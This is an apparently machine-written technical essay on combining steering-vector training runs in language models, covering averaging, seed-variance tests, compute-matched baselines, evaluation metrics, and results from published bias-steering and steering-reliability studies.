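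To look for such a subspace, we can measure the later-layer changes as in the earlier comparison of runs and average them over the prompts for each run. We then scale the n average changes to length 1 and take their SVD, again with random vectors as a control.

A developer could add the shared change directly at the later layer, with its own strength. That layer should not be too late, because Cai and colleagues found that fixed vectors worked well in early and middle layers but poorly near the output. Letting the strength vary with the activation at each token improved the results at all four late layers they tested, but then the intervention is no longer a fixed vector.

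The other option is to keep steering at the original layer and train one new vector there to reproduce the change that the runs share at a later layer. Jacob G-W used this kind of training to copy the effect of a single vector. If the target were the average change over several runs, the new vector would imitate what the runs do in common, even if the original vectors share no direction.

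## Judging whether combining runs made control more reliable

Averaging, ensembling and subspace extraction all turn several runs into one intervention. To find out whether this makes control more reliable, the developer has to repeat the whole process with new runs. One high score isn't enough, because another set of runs might combine into a much worse intervention.

### Repeating the whole combination

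In one workable design, the developer trains 40 runs that differ only in their seed and splits them at random into eight groups of five. The developer combines the vectors in each group by the same rule, then compares the spread of the eight combined vectors' scores with the spread of the 40 single vectors' scores. At the speed Bao and colleagues measured on Gemma-2-2B, the training takes an hour.

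No two groups should share a run, since two five-run averages with four runs in common will score similarly even if averaging doesn't make control more reliable. Any selection, such as the greedy recipe, has to be repeated separately within each group. If one run in ten fails, about 41% of five-run groups will contain at least one failure (1 − 0.9⁵), so the rule for identifying and dropping failed runs is also part of the method being tested.

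Eight groups of five runs are barely enough to show that averaging made scores more consistent. If averaging reduced differences in score as much as it reduces independent noise, the standard deviation would fall to 1/√5, or 45%, of its value for single runs. If scores are roughly normal and the two sets are independent, the 95% interval for the true ratio of the standard deviations, averaged to single, runs from 0.62 to 2.1 times the observed ratio. The observed ratio must therefore be below 0.48 to rule out no improvement. If the true ratio were 0.45, that would happen only about two times in three with eight groups, but more than nine times in ten with 80 runs in sixteen groups.

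Averaging vectors doesn't reduce evaluation noise, so the noise hides part of the benefit. In the earlier example, the seed spread was 3.8 points and the success rate was 70%. Suppose averaging cuts that spread to 1.7 points. With 200 separate prompts per vector, the observed spreads are 5.0 and 3.7 points, a ratio of 0.73. With 2,000 prompts, they are 3.9 and 2.0 points, a ratio of 0.50. The developer should use many prompts and subtract the noise variance from the square of each observed spread.

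### Baselines with the same budget

The mean of the 40 single runs shows what a developer could expect from training once. But five runs take five times as much compute, so the combination also needs to outperform other uses of that compute.

The simplest alternative is to keep the run that scores best of the five on validation prompts. The best of five normally distributed values is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. In the same example, with 200 validation prompts, noise makes the choice imperfect, and the expected gain is about 3.4 points. Selection also narrows the spread across seeds from 3.8 points to about 3.1. Suppose averaging cuts the spread to 1.7 points but leaves the mean at 70%. One average in ten would then score below about 68%, while one selected run in ten would score below about 69%. The averages vary less, but the selected runs score higher even at this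 low end, so averaging would also have to raise the mean to be the better choice.

The budget could also go to a single run with five times the training, repeated with eight seeds to measure how much the results vary. The extra training should use more steps if the validation loss is still falling, and more examples if it isn't.

A difference-in-means vector computed from the same examples is the baseline that takes the least compute. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation* (2025), such vectors beat those from principal components or classifiers on most tasks. Vectors learned by gradient descent can do better, as they did on AxBench. But if the eight averages only match the difference-in-means vector, the developer could have skipped the training.

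As before, every vector gets its own search for α over the same range of effective pushes, and the final comparison uses fresh prompts.

### What to measure

Testing the target behaviour at several steering strengths avoids relying on one value of α. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) test seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they subtract the logit of the unwanted answer from the logit of the wanted answer and average the result over the questions. They then fit a straight line to these averages and call its slope steerability. If the response is linear, doubling a vector's length doubles its slope, so vectors must have equal lengths for their slopes to be comparable.

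An overall score can hide poor control on a group of prompts. Tan and colleagues split their questions by whether the desired answer was A or B and, where relevant, Yes or No. Some vectors steered much better towards one label than the other, and the easier label differed between behaviours. The developer should fix the groups in advance and report the worst group's score for each individual vector and each combined vector.

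Fluency needs to be measured separately. *Genesis Steering* tests vectors over a range of strengths and counts how many of each vector's outputs degenerate, meaning that the text breaks down. It also compares a vector computed from selected examples with vectors computed from ten random subsets of the same size. The same comparison works for greedy selection. If the recipe keeps three runs out of five, comparing them with random sets of three shows whether the choice of runs mattered.

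A general knowledge test such as MMLU can detect damage to unrelated abilities. To test a vector on new types of prompt, Tan and colleagues change the user's message or the system prompt by adding instructions that encourage or discourage the behaviour. They divide the vector's steerability on the new prompts by the steerability of a vector extracted from those prompts, so a ratio of 1 means the original vector works as well as one made for the new prompts. On average, steerability was lower on the changed prompts, especially for the Qwen model. Combined vectors could therefore give similar results on familiar prompts but different results on new ones.

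### When weak steering looks reliable

Weakening every vector reduces the spread between their scores. At α = 0 the vectors have no effect, so their scores agree perfectly. With averages, this smaller spread is easy to mistake for more reliable control, because averaging also shortens the vectors and so weakens them. Five vectors of equal length with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.3 average to only 66% of their original length.

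In the invented example below, the unsteered model shows the behaviour on 20% of prompts and the gain from steering is proportional to α.

| Vectors | Mean success | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single runs, full strength | 70% | 10 points | 20% |
| Single runs, half strength | 45% | 5 points | 20% |
| Averages, case A | 45% | 5 points | 20% |
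| Averages, case B | 45% | 2.5 points | 10% |

In case A, halving α would have done everything that averaging did. In case B, doubling α should bring the averaged vectors to 70% success with a spread of 5 points, half the spread of single runs at the same success rate. The fairest way to compare averaged vectors with single runs is to plot mean success against spread over a range of strengths and compare the spreads at equal success.

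Scores near a limit can also make vectors look more consistent than they are. On one measure of refusal in *Genesis Steering*, every vector for the model Tülu-3-8B scored between 0.983 and 1.000. The spread may be that small only because the scores are close to the maximum. Using harder prompts or measuring a logit difference would leave more room for the scores to differ.

### Steering Vector Ensembles

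The largest published test of averaged steering vectors concerns social bias. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) averaged nine vectors, each made to reduce one type of bias, and called the result a Steering Vector Ensemble. Despite its name, the method averages vectors rather than combining outputs.

The test used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to expose stereotypes. In one question, the police stop two named men for speeding, and the model must say which was driving. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. For each type of bias, an automatic search tried 50 combinations of instruction, contrasting words, prompts, dataset size and steering strength to find the highest accuracy on that type's questions. Each trial computed a vector from the main direction of the activation differences.

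The comparison included a vector computed from all nine datasets combined. The figures below are accuracies in percent, and "single vectors" is the mean accuracy of the nine vectors, each tested on the full benchmark.

| Model | Test | Unsteered | Single vectors | Merged data | Averaged vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | BBQ | 53.6 | 65.5 | 40.5 | 69.3 |
| Mistral | MMLU | 50.3 | 42.8 | 30.5 | 46.6 |
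| Llama | BBQ | 75.9 | 80.1 | 69.5 | 81.6 |
| Llama | MMLU | 52.9 | 56.0 | 42.7 | 58.1 |
| Qwen | BBQ | 84.7 | 86.1 | 85.8 | 86.9 |
| Qwen | MMLU | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 66.9 |

The averaged vector scored higher than the single vectors did on average, on both BBQ and MMLU and for all three models. On BBQ it led by 3.8 points for Mistral, 1.5 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen. On MMLU it still lowered Mistral's score by 3.7 points, but this was a smaller drop than the single vectors caused.

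The lead is less consistent when each single vector faces only the bias it was made for. On average over the nine types, the averaged vector was then 3.5 points better for Mistral and 0.5 better for Llama, but 0.5 worse for Qwen. It lost in eight of the 27 comparisons:

| Model | Type of bias | Its own vector | Averaged vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Disability | 66.4% | 65.4% |
| Llama | Gender | 76.1% | 72.6% |
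| Llama | Sexuality | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| Qwen | Disability | 79.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen | Gender | 83.2% | 82.1% |
| Qwen | Nationality | 85.3% | 83.9% |
| Qwen | Sexuality | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| Qwen | Socioeconomic status | 89.4% | 89.0% |

Using the averaged vector instead of each type's own vector raised the lowest accuracy among the types. That accuracy rose from 55.2% to 59.0% for Mistral, by 1.8 points for Llama, and by 0.1 points for Qwen.

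The search used the BBQ questions themselves, so the best evidence comes from two kinds of question that it didn't use, which combine race with either gender or socioeconomic status.

| Model | Unseen questions | Unsteered | Mean of nine vectors | Best of nine | Averaged vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Race and gender | 55.0% | 67.0% | 71.7% | 64.5% |
| Mistral | Race and status | 55.7% | 67.0% | 69.2% | 68.3% |
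| Llama | Race and gender | 80.0% | 85.4% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Llama | Race and status | 83.3% | 85.1% | 87.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen | Race and gender | 86.6% | 88.2% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| Qwen | Race and status | 89.2% | 89.2% | 90.7% | 90.2% |

The averaged vector beat the single vectors' average score in five of the six tests, but it never beat the best single vector. A developer couldn't have known in advance which single vector would be best, though, and averaging protected against drawing a poor one. In nine of 54 cases, a single vector did no better than the unsteered model, while the averaged vector improved on that model every time.

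Unequal tuning may explain part of the averaged vector's lead on the main test. Siddique and colleagues searched strengths from −2 to 2 for single vectors but tested the averaged vector at strengths from −5 to 5. At 5, it scored 69.5% on BBQ with Mistral, close to the 69.3% in the main comparison. Averaging shortens the vector, so it needs a larger multiplier to compensate. But if the nine vectors have length 1 and an average cosine similarity above about 0.06, a multiplier of 5 pushes the activation further than any single vector could at 2.

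The poor result for merged data also has more than one possible explanation. Siddique and colleagues suggest that a very general dataset obscures the patterns specific to each bias. Another possibility is that the vector was applied backwards. The main direction of a set of differences has no natural sign, and a reversed vector would also score below the unsteered model. The paper doesn't describe a search over strength and sign for the merged vector.

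The experiment doesn't measure seed variance. The nine vectors differ in bias type and dataset, and they were not trained with gradient descent. Each model also has only one averaged vector, so there is no spread to compare.

In a later version of the paper, Siddique and colleagues drop the averaged vector and list combining bias vectors as future work. They test single vectors on Mistral, with separate questions for training, validation and testing. On the validation questions, a steering strength of 1.6 raised BBQ accuracy by 13.6 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.8, and BBQ accuracy fell at higher strengths. The vector for religious bias raised BBQ accuracy from 51.2% to 58.0% but lowered the score on StereoSet, another bias test, from 87.6 to 83.5, so it is useful to test the same behaviour in a second way.

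### Earlier combinations and the missing seed test

Averaging steering vectors predates this work. In an early informal experiment, an independent researcher used several computed vectors to make GPT-2-XL write about weddings, and scored each text by the probability GPT-3 assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the text mentioned weddings. The three best vectors worked on different prompts. Their average scored higher than any one of them because it rarely did worse on a prompt and sometimes did better.

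A commenter objected that the averaged vector made the model focus too narrowly on weddings. For instance, given an opening about science and superstition, the model turned abruptly to wedding experts. The GPT-3 score rewarded any mention of weddings, so it couldn't detect this problem. The researcher had also chosen the three vectors by their scores on the same test.

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) averages five vectors, each of which steers a model from a different source word, such as "treasury" or "lender", towards the same target word, such as "bank". Their cosine similarities are about 0.3 to 0.4, but the vectors differ because of their source words, not their random seeds.

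No published experiment appears to have trained a steering vector repeatedly on one dataset with different seeds, combined the runs, and checked whether the combinations vary less than single runs. Wang and colleagues trained five vectors for the same function and compared their directions, but didn't combine them. *Topological Steering* gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean gain over five seeds, which works out to about 0.0065 to 0.0119. This interval describes the average run, and one of the five gains (0.0127) lies outside it. Adding runs would narrow the interval by making the estimate of the mean more precise, but it wouldn't make the next trained vector more reliable.

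Bagging trains a model on each of many random subsets of the data and averages the predictions. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) proves that averaging over V independently drawn subsets reduces the variance caused by random choices to 1/V of a single model's. If single predictions have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of 6.3 points with five models in each average and 2.0 points with 50. For any method with bounded predictions, a large enough V therefore gives nearly the same result with any seed.

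The proof covers averaged predictions, so it is relevant to an output ensemble that averages probabilities on fixed text. It doesn't cover vector averages, whose effect can differ from the average of the vectors' effects. It also concerns only stability, and an ensemble can be stable while giving the same wrong answer with every seed.

### Failures that averaging leaves in place

Computed steering vectors can be stable without being reliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered a Llama 2 model on the 36 sets of two-choice questions discussed earlier, using seven kinds of training prompt. Steering helped on average with every kind, but it moved the model away from the wanted answer on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the kind. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

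The vectors themselves were very stable. When Braun and colleagues recomputed a vector from random samples of 200 to 500 examples, the results had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another. Averaging five vectors with pairwise similarities of 0.99 would raise similarity to the common mean only from 0.995 to 0.999, which is far too small a change to fix a third of the questions.

When learned vectors differ between seeds, averaging them makes the effect on each question more consistent, even when that effect is in the wrong direction. Suppose steering changes the logit difference by a mean of +1 across seeds on some questions and −1 on others. In both cases, the standard deviation between seeds is 2, the deviations are independent and normal, and the effect is linear in the vector.

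| Share of cases steered the wrong way | One run | Average of five | Average of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a mean effect of +1 | 31% | 13% | 0% |
| Questions with a mean effect of −1 | 69% | 87% | 100% |
| All questions, if a third have −1 | 44% | 38% | 33% |

The developer can separate the two kinds of question by counting how many of the fair test's 40 runs steer each question the wrong way. If 10 do, averaging will probably help, but if 38 do, perhaps because the vectors from every seed favor one answer label, averaging will make the failure more certain.

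The random choice of examples can affect a learned vector more than the seed that sets its starting values. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studies directions found by training a classifier to separate examples of a concept from randomly chosen ones. Changing the classifier's starting values had almost no effect on how much the directions varied, while using more random examples reduced the variation. Vectors trained through a whole language model may depend more on their starting values, but this result is a reason to vary the data separately from the starting values.

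Suppose the mean squared deviation of a learned vector is 25, of which 10 comes from the sampled examples and 15 from the other random choices. Averaging five seeds trained on one sample reduces it to 10 + 15/5 = 13, while averaging five runs that each use newly drawn examples reduces it to 25/5 = 5. The eight groups of a fair test should follow whichever procedure the developer intends to use. If all 40 runs share one sample, the test cannot measure the part of the deviation that comes from the data.

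### Behaviours without one clear direction

More or better examples may not help if the model has no single direction for the behaviour. A difference-in-means steering vector is the average of the activation differences between paired examples, and these differences can cancel. In Braun's experiments, the individual differences had similar lengths for all behaviours. They were about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences for a behaviour have the same length, their mean cosine similarity with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest.

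Making the differences agree was not enough to make steering reliable. When the prompt had an added instruction and no answer attached, vectors from only ten pairs of examples had similarities above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviours, but this kind of prompt steered no more reliably than the others. High agreement between seeds could also be misleading if every run finds the same inadequate direction.

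Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for measurements that predict when steering will work, using six models and 38 datasets. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖m‖²/(V₊ + V₋)

The ratio is ‖m‖²/(V₊ + V₋), where m is the difference-in-means vector and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations with and without the behaviour. If m has length 4 and each variance is 80, the ratio is 16/160 = 0.1. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall, 0.69 to 0.82 for individual models, and still 0.74 after controlling for differences between datasets or between layers. The average agreement between the individual activation differences and the steering vector predicted steerability almost as well.

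To see why, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from a known direction plus interfering features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction. Its correlation with the number of interfering features active at once was only −0.33, and its correlation with how much the features overlapped was close to zero.

A low ratio can have two causes that need different remedies. With n independent examples of each class, the sampling error in m has a mean squared length of (V₊ + V₋)/n, which is 1/(n × SNR) of the squared length of m. At a ratio of 0.1 and n = 250, the computed vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the true difference in means. At a ratio of 0.004, the similarity is only 0.71, and ten times as many examples would raise it to 0.95. Averaging vectors from separate samples would also reduce the sampling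 error. But sampling error is not the problem if vectors from separate samples already agree closely and still steer badly, as in Braun's experiments.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only difference-in-means vectors on multiple-choice questions and did not measure fluency. Their results are correlations, and they say it is unclear whether the same measurements predict success for vectors learned by optimisation. But both measurements need only the training examples' activations, so a developer can compute them before training 40 runs. If both are low and more examples don't improve the computed vector, the developer can train a few vectors to check whether optimisation finds a direction that the computed vector misses. If those vectors fail on the same prompts, the developer should change the examples or the form of the intervention before adding more seeds.
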